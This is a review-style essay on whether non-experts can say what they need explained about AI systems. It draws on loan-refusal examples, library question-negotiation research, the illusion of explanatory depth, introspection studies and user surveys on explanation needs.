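# Can People Say What They Need Explained About AI Systems? Eliciting Explanation Needs from Non-Experts

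## What an explanation need is, and three ways to measure one

Explainable AI is the research field that develops and studies ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems learn from data, and the resulting model can contain millions of interacting variables, so even its builders cannot tell why it produced a given output just by inspecting it. An AI explanation is information about how or why such a system behaves as it does. An explanation need is a gap in someone's understanding of a system that an explanation could close, whether or not the person has noticed it. Designers usually find these gaps by asking people. Software engineers call this elicitation, a term that also covers observation and other ways of finding out what people need.

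Some researchers use "need" more narrowly. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, hold that a need arises whenever a stakeholder in a piece of software wants an explanation of it. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) instead traces the need to a lack of understanding, which a person can have without wanting to fix it. If a need is a wish, a questionnaire is more or less enough to identify it, because people can hardly be mistaken about what they want. It is an open question whether people can also report gaps in their own understanding.

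An explanation need belongs to a particular person in a particular situation. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) quotes a definition of explainability from earlier software research that includes both. Under this definition, a system is explainable with respect to some aspect, for some addressee, in some context, if and only if an explainer can give that addressee information that enables them to understand the aspect in that context. The explainer does not have to be the system itself and could be, for example, a bank clerk.

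### One refusal, six kinds of explanation

The field's standard example is a refused loan application. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine an automated system refusing a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. She would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. The table adds invented details to show what the bank could tell her.

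| Her question | Kind of explanation | What the bank might tell her |
|---|---|---|
| What counted most? | Factor importance | Your income counted most against you, then your existing debt. Your years in one job counted in your favour. |
| Why did I get a refusal when my colleague got a loan? | Contrastive | You earn the same, but your colleague has no debt. |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual | On £45,000, with everything else the same, you would have got the loan. |
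| What happened to people like me? | Similar case | A past customer with much the same income and debt fell behind on repayments. |
| How often is the system wrong? | Performance | Of every 100 people it approves, about six fail to repay. |
| Where does its information come from? | Data | We built it on our own past loans. Your debts come from a credit agency's file. |

The contrastive answer depends on a comparison the applicant may never state. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, draw on philosophy and psychology to argue that why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?", with the Q often left implicit. An applicant who is thinking of a luckier colleague needs to hear about the debt, while one who expected a smaller loan rather than none needs a different answer, even though their questions sound the same. Miller et al. warn that it may not be easy to find out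 which Q a person has in mind.

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual more exactly, as a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and all others had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. There are usually many such changes, though (clearing the debt would also have got our applicant her loan), and the smallest is not always the most useful. Holding everything else constant is also a problem, because other things in people's lives change while they work towards a higher income. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a sample notice for a refused borrower, which warns that the advice holds only as long as the borrower does not open a checking account. Without that warning, the counterfactual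 could mislead the borrower even if it were formally correct.

The last two rows of the table concern the system as a whole and would not count as explanations in much of the machine-learning literature. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) take a broader view in *Questioning the AI*. Their XAI Question Bank, a list of questions users might ask about an AI system, covers training data and performance as well as individual decisions. The broader view seems right here, since a person who is unsure whether to believe the system at all may find its error rate more useful than any explanation of her own case.

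The applicant can't learn from any of the six whether she is a bad risk. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from proxies for the real causes, so people may learn little about the world from an accurate explanation of the model. Those who expect to learn why they are not creditworthy can easily mistake an explanation of the system's decision for that answer.

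### Whose need?

The applicant is a decision subject, meaning someone the system helps decide about, and she may never operate it. The loan officer who reads its recommendations is an expert in the field of use, who knows lending well but may know nothing about machine learning. The developers want explanations so they can find faults and improve the system. A lay user is anyone who uses an AI system without expertise in AI, so the loan officer is usually a lay user too, as is the applicant if she checks her chances in the bank's app.

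These people want different explanations of the same refusal. A developer can work with a ranked list of a hundred inputs that would be useless to the applicant. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) observed in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that researchers had mostly tested explanations as aids to expert decision-makers, such as clinicians, whose information needs probably differ from those of someone who receives a credit score. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) found in *Information That Matters* that explanations still rarely addressed the needs of the people affected by decisions, many of whom are AI novices.

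Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They judged 17 papers on the reading list of an explainable AI workshop to be on topic. Four of the 17 cited relevant social science, and only one of those four built its model on it. The sample was tiny, and they offered it only as an illustration. In 2020, Liao and colleagues also complained that the field relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and they proposed starting from the questions users ask. Such complaints are a large part of why designers now go to users first.

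In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. That figure is probably too low, since a keyword search includes papers that were never meant for lay readers and misses human studies described in other terms. But even if the true share were ten times higher, most explanation methods would still have been published without anyone testing them on people.

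### Stated, requested, helpful

One could measure three different things to learn what the applicant needs. Her stated need is what she says she wants explained when someone asks her. A requested explanation is one that she asks for or opens while using the system, spending some time or attention to do so. A helpful explanation is one that measurably improves what she understands, decides or can do.

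Suppose the bank interviews her before launching the system. She says she would want to know which factors count and how much each one weighs. Some months later the system refuses her. In the refusal notice, she skips the link to the factors and opens the one about what would have to change. She learns about the £45,000 and sets out to raise her income by half. Neither she nor the bank knows that the credit agency's file still includes the debt she paid off last year. If the notice had shown the debt on record and where the figure came from, she could have had it corrected and got her loan.

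In this story the stated need is for factor weights, the requested explanation is the counterfactual, and the helpful one is the entry about data, which she neither named nor opened. The case is invented, and the three may not differ so clearly in practice. But there is no reason to assume that they coincide, and readers often treat a study that measured only one of them as if it had measured another. Binns and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which users of a news recommender said they wanted explanations, but getting reasons for the recommendations did not change how many articles they opened. Later studies have also found that the explanations people prefer can differ from those that improve their decisions.

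Another measure is how well informed people feel. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed people an automated loan decision and randomly varied how much explanation came with it: the relevant factors, their importance, counterfactuals, or combinations of these. The amount of information affected how adequately informed people felt, and those who felt better informed tended to rate the system as more trustworthy. These outcomes are perceptions, so they do not show that the extra information would have helped anyone spot a mistaken refusal.

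*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives "helpful" a precise meaning. It values an explanation by how much the explanation can improve decisions on a specified task, and it separates the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the improvement people actually achieve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that loan officers judge 70 applications in 100 correctly without an explanation and 74 with it, while a perfect reasoner with the same explanation would reach 85. The explanation then adds 4 correct judgments per 100 out of a possible 15, and an interview would reveal neither figure.

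This approach requires someone to specify the goal first, and the ranking of explanations can change with the goal. If the applicant accepts the refusal and wants a loan next year, the counterfactual may serve her well. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse, which aims at a future decision, and distinguish it from contestability, which aims at overturning a past one. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking why the system reached a decision from asking whether the decision was correct.

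Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would serve both purposes. A notice that mentions an income of £30,000 does alert an applicant who earns £40,000 to the error. But it doesn't help our applicant, because the notice leaves out the variable that is wrong in her case. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and suggest letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" cases on the system. Our applicant could then enter a debt of zero and see the refusal change to an approval, but she would have to think of trying it.

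*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) takes this point further. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That looks absurd and suggests that the model gets some cases like hers wrong, but it doesn't establish that the model was wrong about her. By its own standards, a bank should reconsider when there is evidence that its information about her is false, that it neglected facts that would change the decision, or that equally well-supported models disagree about her. Standard explanations leave out most of this evidence, and an applicant who has only ever seen standard explanations is unlikely to ask for it.

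People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. Some want to learn how lending works or how to manage their money, and others want to feel that the bank has treated them with respect. In the laboratory part of Binns and colleagues' study, 19 people thought aloud about fictional refusals, and several found it demeaning to see a person judged by statistics about others. One approved of a refusal that gave £2,000 more income as a way to succeed, while another complained that demographic percentages gave a person nothing to act on. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran a loan experiment with 267 people. Explanations improved participants' view of how fairly the process informed applicants, while a right to contest improved their view of the procedure. An explanation may therefore not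 be the best way to show respect.

### From a need to a requirement

A need is a fact about a person, whereas an explainability requirement is a specification, written for developers, of what the system must explain, to whom and when. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) add in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that it must specify the form, the level of detail and the criteria by which the team will accept the result. A requirement for the applicant might be that whenever the system refuses a loan, the notice lists in plain language each debt on record and its source, and that at least nine in ten test readers can find the entry they would dispute. "Users want transparency" is not a requirement in this sense, because nobody could build or test it.

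Some needs don't call for an explanation on the screen. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish requirements for a direct reply to the user, for an explanation inside the application, and for a change to the system that removes the source of confusion. For example, the bank could ask applicants to confirm their debts before the system decides, so that the need rarely arises.

Measuring explanation needs matters because offering every explanation to everyone is expensive and can confuse or mislead people. Wachter and colleagues went some way towards this when they proposed counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions. Martens and colleagues count explanations to people who got their credit among those that nobody wants. In their example, a card company that spends one cent on explaining each of 100 million daily transactions pays a million dollars a day. They also describe a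 refused applicant who receives a list of 100 features when a $200 rise in income would have been enough, and a credit officer so overwhelmed by technical scores that he ignores a model that would have improved his lending. A convincing explanation can also have the opposite effect and lead people to follow bad advice.

Even a short and accurate explanation can do harm if the reader did not need it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, notes that explaining what someone already understands may suggest to them that they have misunderstood it. Somebody therefore has to choose what to leave out, and in lending that is normally the bank. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the bank must then judge what is best for the applicant to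 know, and can fit that judgement to her needs only by asking for more of her private information.

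## Why people may not know what they need explained

A bank that wants to know what to tell the applicant could ask her. Librarians have long worked this way, and in their experience people seldom begin with the question they need answered. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Robert Taylor (1968) interviewed librarians in specialist technical libraries about how they find out what a visitor wants. He considered this process one of the most complex things people do in conversation, because the visitor has to describe something he does not know.

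### From a vague doubt to a question

Taylor distinguished four levels of need, with no sharp boundaries between them. The table shows each level for the refused loan applicant, whose real problem is that her credit file still lists a debt she has paid off.

| Level | What Taylor meant by it | The refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | The actual need, still unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Something about the refusal bothers her. |
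| Conscious | A description in the person's own mind of an ill-defined area of doubt, probably ambiguous and rambling | "I finally cleared that debt, I've never missed the rent, and my colleague got a loan." |
| Formalized | A reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms | "What did the bank hold against me?" |
| Compromised | The question recast to fit what the system can deliver | She opens the link about what would have to change, because the notice offers only that and a list of factors. |

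The useful clue here is the cleared debt, which she mentions in the rambling version of her question but leaves out when she tidies it. This is why Taylor wanted librarians to treat the opening request as a starting point and work back from it to the formalized need, or even the conscious one. His interviewees gave many examples. One visitor's request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into research for a company proposal on commercial aviation, and another who wanted to check a place name turned out to need information on rat repellents.

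The librarians asked about five things: the subject, the visitor's purpose, the visitor's background, how the request fitted the way the library organised its files, and what kind of answer the visitor would accept. A bank clerk who asked about the same things might learn that the applicant is asking about this refusal, needs the money now, and has never seen a credit file. The clerk might also learn that what the applicant calls "my debts" is an entry the bank gets from an agency, and that she would accept a figure she could check. The clerk would then have a good idea of what to show her, even though she never asked for it.

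Most of the librarians thought purpose mattered most. Taylor observed that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. If our applicant says she needs the money now, we can tell that a counterfactual about next year's income would be a poor answer. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) repeats the psychologist Frank Keil's list of purposes, which an interviewer might listen for: people seek explanations to predict similar events, to find out why something failed, to justify an action, to establish who is to blame, or for the pleasure of understanding.

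Taylor also separated questions from commands. Someone who gives a command knows exactly what they want and how the system is organised, and he thought that library users rarely knew how it was organised. Researchers who use a questionnaire to ask people to tick the explanations they would like are treating the ticks as commands. One of Taylor's librarians complained that putting a request in writing "doesn't help one bit", because the writer gets no feedback.

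Taylor's evidence for all this is thin. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that Taylor did not explain how he chose his interviewees or how he analysed their answers. The four levels did not come from the interviews, since he had already set them out in an earlier article and credited them partly to another author. In his longer report (1967), Taylor thanks eleven specialists by name, at places such as Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, so their visitors were largely engineers and scientists with a definite job to do. Such people presumably find it easier than most to say what they are looking for. The levels are useful for describing where a need can get lost, but not for estimating how often this happens.

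### Knowing too little to ask

In Taylor's account, the need exists from the start and changes as the person puts it into words. The information scientist Nicholas Belkin, whose work Pikas says Taylor influenced, was more pessimistic. In *Anomalous States of Knowledge as a Basis for Information Retrieval* (1980), he held that people look for information when they recognise an anomaly in what they know, such as a gap or a contradiction. They generally cannot specify what would resolve it, because that would require knowing something about what they are missing. Search systems of the time looked for documents that matched the request, which suits people who already know roughly what the answer would contain. Belkin wanted people to describe their problem instead and the system to work out what might help.

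For the bank, this would mean asking "What puzzles you about this decision?" rather than "Which explanation would you like?". The applicant could answer the first question without knowing that credit files exist. But even Belkin's model starts from an anomaly that the person has recognised. An applicant who assumes that her income explains the refusal isn't puzzled, so she has no problem to describe.

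In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (1979), Miyake and Norman tested how much people must know before they can ask questions. Students learned to use a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a difficult one. Some had trained on an editor beforehand, and others were beginners. The beginners asked more questions than the trained students when using the easy manual, but fewer when using the difficult one, apparently because they followed too little of the text to see what they didn't understand.

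This was a small laboratory study of a single skill, and a count of questions does not measure their quality. Still, it is a reason not to assume that users who ask no questions are satisfied. They may have understood the system or may be completely lost, and a designer cannot tell which by counting questions alone.

Knowing the field where an AI system is used can help people ask questions about the system, even if they don't know about AI. A loan officer knows that credit files contain old debts and can ask about them without knowing how the model works. A machine-learning engineer who has never worked in lending might not think to ask. Some researchers therefore give participants information during an interview and choose what to cover next based on the participants' questions.

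### Feeling that one already understands

People can also have a gap in their understanding without noticing it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people often have one without the other. Much of the evidence goes back to Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. Someone under this illusion believes they understand how a thing works until they have to explain it.

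As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 meant a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 meant little more than a vague image. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. They re-rated their understanding along the way.

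People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The first experiment involved only 16 Yale graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern in other groups. The drop was smaller when they warned people about the test. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or recipes. One likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital, but it is hard to say what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain.

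Knowing the names of the parts adds to the illusion, because people who can name the main components of a system often assume that they also understand how those components work. Lending systems seem likely to produce this mistake, since an applicant who knows that the bank looks at income, debts and employment may feel that she knows how it decides. People may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A designer who hears the same question about an AI system has to find out which kind of answer the person wants.

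*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated ones. Explaining therefore seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general. An interviewer could ask users to explain a system to get them to admit that they understand it less well than they thought, but would still have to find out which part they don't understand.

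### The illusion with AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform, where a model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into contributions from each input. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table, where facts that raised the predicted risk were shaded red and those that lowered it were shaded blue. They could also load more requests and try out invented borrowers.

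Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 did the study alone online. The online group first looked at predictions without explanations for up to five minutes. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how they had done. The table shows how well participants thought they understood the model after each stage, on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

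| Rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On this scale, a 4 meant that people thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something from the explanations, but much less than their ratings suggest.

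It is less clear whether this is quite the illusion Rozenblit and Keil described. In their experiments, trying to explain was enough to lower people's ratings. Here that happened only with a moderator present, when 48% of participants lowered their rating after writing their account. Online, 25% did, and the average did not change significantly. Online ratings fell only when people saw their scores, which might reflect a bad mark on a hard test as much as any discovery about their own understanding. The moderated group also spent longer writing, about eleven minutes against seven, so explaining may reveal gaps only to people who make an effort, and many participants in online surveys probably don't.

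The 4.33 may be the most relevant figure for elicitation. Online participants gave themselves this rating before they had seen any explanation, when they had only a table of borrowers and predictions. They already felt that they roughly knew which inputs mattered, so it seems fair to infer that they would have asked for little explanation, though Chromik and colleagues did not ask at that point what they wanted explained.

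### Mistaken beliefs about the system

People who misunderstand how a system works can end up asking about the wrong things. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants, recruited at a London university, had used other conversational AI but not Copilot. They thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend trip.

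Participants most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that condenses its results. This is close to the truth, since Copilot draws on Bing searches, but it leaves out that a language model writes the answer and may include claims the pages do not support. Participants knew that such systems can make things up, but when an answer came with citations, they mostly took the citations as proof that it was accurate and saw no need to open them.

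One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link to a page from an NHS trust, part of Britain's public health service. The interviewer asked what the page was about. The page described a mnemonic with "thyme" in its name, used for talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was right because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts. The important question, whether the cited page supported the claim, came up only because the interviewer raised it.

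Participants also frequently blamed themselves when Copilot did not find what they wanted, feeling that a better prompt would have worked. People who think this way will tell a designer that they need help writing prompts. Some of them do, but others may have asked for something Copilot could not deliver however they phrased it, and they have no reason to ask about its limits. This self-blame resembles what Mueller and colleagues call a knowledge shield, an argument that lets a learner keep a mistaken belief despite evidence against it. Many participants also believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question later if its sources had not changed. People who believe this see no point in asking twice, although it is an easy way to find out how much a language model's answers vary.

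During the sessions, nobody asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data. The participants may have had such questions and not asked them, because they had tasks to finish and the interviewers had a policy of not answering questions about how the system worked. The study had 20 participants, most of them young women at one university, so it can't establish how common each belief is. It does illustrate well how a half-correct belief can do more than ignorance to stop people from asking a question, since someone with no idea where Copilot's answers came from might have wondered about it.

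More explanation may not correct such beliefs. Chromik's thesis notes that people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. The author expects this to get worse as access becomes easier.

### Reporting the causes of one's own judgements

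Interviewers often follow up by asking people why, for example, they distrust a result or prefer one explanation to another. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

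In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". This roughly doubled how often they named Tide when later asked for a detergent. When asked why, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what tends to influence a choice. In support, they reported that outsiders who guessed at the causes gave much the same answers as the people who had made the judgements.

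If this is right, an applicant who says she distrusts the bank's system because it is "a black box" may be repeating a common idea about AI when her distrust actually came from the tone of the letter. A designer who acts on her answer will explain the wrong thing.

This conclusion has had serious critics. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that participants in many of the experiments saw only one version of the situation, so they couldn't make the comparison that let experimenters detect an influence. They also suggested that people may report more accurately on tasks that are new and interesting to them, and a loan refusal is surely both. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, offered a different explanation of the stocking result. A shopper who works from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever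 it seems at least as good as the last will tend to end up on the right. But she is judging quality, and is correct to deny that she chose by position.

Other critics accept that people often make up reasons afterwards, but ask when their reports are more accurate. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report fairly reliably on what they are attending to at the moment, but become unreliable when a question forces them to infer something they never had in mind. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, borrowed an experiment in which people choose between photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, and the people then defend their choice. In the original version, people noticed about 20% of the swaps. They noticed 80% when a trained interviewer first helped them describe how they had made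 the choice.

So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Nisbett and Wilson's. People are poor at naming influences they never noticed, especially long after the event and without help. Taylor's advice still holds, because his librarians asked visitors what they planned to do with the information, and people usually know their plans. The loan applicant can reliably say that she needs the money by spring, but she is less reliable about what made the refusal seem unfair.

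### What surprise can do

People do ask good questions without much help when something surprises them. In *When People Ask "Why" Questions, and the Heuristics of Attributional Search*, Wong and Weiner (1981) asked students what questions they would ask themselves after various successes and failures. Questions about causes were most common after failures and unexpected outcomes. Many of these outcomes were imagined, so the answers may reflect hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would want in an imagined situation and what they want in a real one. But the finding is consistent with how people behave when using real systems.

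Surprise also helps people form the question. The comparison behind a why-question often goes unstated, but a surprised person already has one in mind, between what happened and what she expected. In the lending study, six participants thought aloud while they explored the explanations, and single odd cases guided most of them. One noticed an unusually strong effect in one borrower's row and realised from it that the inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the others. Some participants then asked for examples of such interactions, a specific need that few lay users would have named in an interview beforehand.

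Surprise misled others. Chromik and colleagues give the example of someone who concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, thought this made no sense, and overlooked the effect of another input. Some participants assumed that increasing an input must always push the prediction in the same direction, and they judged the AI illogical when they found a counterexample. When a result looked out of place to the Copilot users, they often suspected that someone had paid for it to appear, because they had learned from years of using search engines and social media to watch for advertising. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it was also something they already knew to ask about. Surprise can make people notice that something needs explaining, but what they then ask about still depends on what they know, much as Miyake and Norman would have predicted.

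Surprise also depends on what people expect. An applicant who expected a refusal will not be surprised by one, even if it rests on a mistake. Someone who gets a loan she hoped for but cannot afford will not be surprised either. The thyme answer was plausible, so its reader had no reason to look at the source. Errors that match people's expectations are probably the hardest to discover by asking those people, and they may do as much harm as surprising ones.

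### Which steps fail, and for whom

Noticing a gap in one's understanding seems to be the least reliable step toward asking a question, and expertise helps only partly. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, cites a finding that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. But psychologists have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts too, and Chromik and colleagues mention an earlier study in which even data scientists took visual explanations at face value and missed problems in their data and models. People are least likely to notice a gap when the result looks plausible or welcome, however much they know about AI.

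People mostly fail to work out what they are missing when they do not know the field in which the system operates. This particularly disadvantages decision subjects. A loan applicant, for example, has seen only one letter, while the loan officer has seen hundreds of files and knows what tends to be wrong with them. Lay users of general-purpose assistants such as Copilot fall between the two. They know enough from search engines to ask some good questions, but may think there are no others to ask.

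Difficulty finding the words is easier to overcome, at least in conversation. An interviewer can ask what the person is trying to do and listen to the full, unedited answer, even if it rambles. A form with a box for questions offers no such help, which probably most disadvantages people who write little or feel embarrassed about what they don't know.

The final compromise depends more on the designer than on the user. People fit their questions to what they think the system can answer, so their requests often reflect the available options as much as their needs. Our applicant chose between two links because the notice had only two. She might well have opened a third link showing her recorded debts, although she would not have thought to ask for it.

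## What goes wrong when people are asked directly

Many people who notice a gap in their understanding don't connect it with the word "explanation" when a researcher asks what they would like explained. For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people in the United States who used search engines every day and had no background in computing. The interviewer asked when they had last doubted a search engine's results, watched them repeat a search from their own browsing history, and asked what further information would have helped. The participants wanted page previews, longer descriptions, pictures, and signs of credibility such as publication dates or visitor numbers, but none of them mentioned explanations.

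The interviewer then defined a search explanation as any feature that made the system easier to understand. She showed participants the text snippets under each result and the explanations that Google already provides, gave them a written list of other types, and had mock results about California wildfires ready for anyone who wanted more examples. Some still found the idea difficult, and two never understood it. None of the 12 participants had known that Google and Bing already offered extra information about each result behind a small icon.

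The definition of "explanation" may be part of the difficulty, since it covers everything from a snippet to an account of the ranking. Under that definition, the participants had already been asking for explanations. One participant said that a highly ranked page was probably trustworthy, but didn't know why and wondered whether it was because many people visited it. This is an explanation need, but a researcher who counted only requests that used the word "explanation" would miss it.

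The same confusion can affect ratings. In a survey before the interviews, the participants had rated how helpful explanations would be for six kinds of search. Nine of the 12 chose "very helpful" for learning about a broad topic, and ten chose "not helpful" for questions with a single clear answer, such as the date of an election. This pattern is sensible, but at least two people had rated something they could not understand even when an interviewer later explained it, and their ratings alone would not have revealed this.

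### Imagining a need

Designers usually want to know what to explain before they have built the system, so they ask people to imagine using it. This risks hypothetical bias. The term comes from economics, where researchers sometimes measure how much people value something with no market price, such as a clean lake, by asking what they would pay for it. When economists have compared such answers with what people pay when real money is at stake, the imagined payments have usually been higher.

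*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "hypothetical bias" to open questions about explanations, because people have to work out which explanations they might have wanted. The paper borrows the term from economics and does not measure how large the bias is for explanations. The analogy is also loose. Someone asked to put a price on a lake knows what a lake is, and their answer tends to be wrong in a known direction. Someone who imagines using new software has to predict where it will confuse them, and could easily name problems that never occur and miss those that do.

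Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, call it unreasonable to expect future users to make such predictions. Their own experiment shows how hard this is. They gave nine people a series of tasks in Microsoft Excel, including three designed to create a need for explanation. In one, participants had to rotate text by 45 degrees without instructions. In another, they had to make a graph that turned out different from the one in the instructions. In the third, they were told how to create a pivot table but not what a pivot table is. Screen recordings showed signs of a need, such as long pauses or wrong entries, in five people for the first task and seven for the second, but in nobody for the third. Some participants may have made a pivot table without knowing what it was, since a recording can't show confusion that doesn't slow anyone down. Still, if researchers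 who know the software and choose the task cannot reliably predict where people will get stuck, a customer who has never seen the product will probably do no better.

One way around this is to ask people about needs they have already had. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) used open questions about needs that had come up when people used software, so that participants had a real situation in mind and the wording did not suggest an answer. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues did something similar with 66 people, who named the three programs they had used most recently and could list up to five explanation needs for each. To help them remember, the form gave an example of each type of need. The participants listed 163 needs, about two and a half each out of a possible fifteen. Of these, 99 concerned how to operate the software and 35 how it behaved.

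Everyday software may leave people with few questions, but memory is also selective. In more than 60% of cases, participants said that the need had come with a negative emotion, most often annoyance, and annoying moments are presumably easier to remember than quiet ones. Our loan applicant would remember being puzzled by the refusal, but not the wrong entry in her credit file, because she never knew about it. People also can't remember using a system that hasn't been built yet.

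### Saying yes to everything

Researchers can describe possible explanations and ask people which ones they want, so that people don't have to imagine them. In *Designing End-User Personas for Explainability Requirements Using Mixed Methods Research*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2023) found that people then tend to accept whatever they are offered, whether or not they need it. They called this the why-not mentality, because accepting an explanation in a survey seems to have no downside.

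*Developing Personas for Explainability Requirements by Means of a User Study*, a bachelor's thesis by one of them (Puglisi, 2023), appears to describe the same study. The aim was to create personas, invented users who each stand for a group of real ones with similar needs. Seventy people answered questions about features of familiar apps, ten in interviews and the rest online. The table shows how many wanted an explanation in each case.

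| What the question was about | Wanted it | Neutral or didn't care | Did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a site such as YouTube recommends certain content | 45 | 12 | 13 |
| A reminder from Google Mail that an attachment is missing | 63 | 1 | 6 |
| More information when Spotify reports only that something went wrong | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| More information about what a phone-cleaning app does | 60 | 7 | 3 |
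| The reason for a traffic jam or delay in Google Maps | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| Elaborate directions for each route in Google Maps | 59 | 8 | 3 |

In answer to another question, 61 of the 70 said they already knew why they got the recommendations they did. So at least 36 people asked for an explanation of something they thought they understood. Of the 22 people who said they knew how the phone cleaner worked, 15 still wanted to know more.

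The interviews suggest that some people who said they needed an explanation meant only that it would be nice to have one. Several told the interviewer that they didn't really care and wouldn't miss an explanation if they didn't get one. One said that a little explanation was better than none.

Some people who said yes had a real reason to. A phone cleaner can delete files the user wanted to keep, and someone who knows roughly how it works may still want to check what it is about to remove. Puglisi interprets the 15 answers this way. The attachment reminder is arguably a warning rather than an explanation, so the 63 people who said yes to it may have wanted a useful feature. One respondent made the opposite mistake, saying no to the reminder and then writing a comment in favour of it. Because the survey did not compare the answers with what people did, it doesn't show how many of the explanations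 people would have left unread.

A designer can learn little from answers like these. Puglisi wanted to sort the respondents into groups, but could only use the question about recommendations, because nearly everyone had given the same answer to the others. Much of the personas' character comes from the ten interviews. They include an "Overthinker" worried about privacy and a "Minimalist" who wants everything kept brief.

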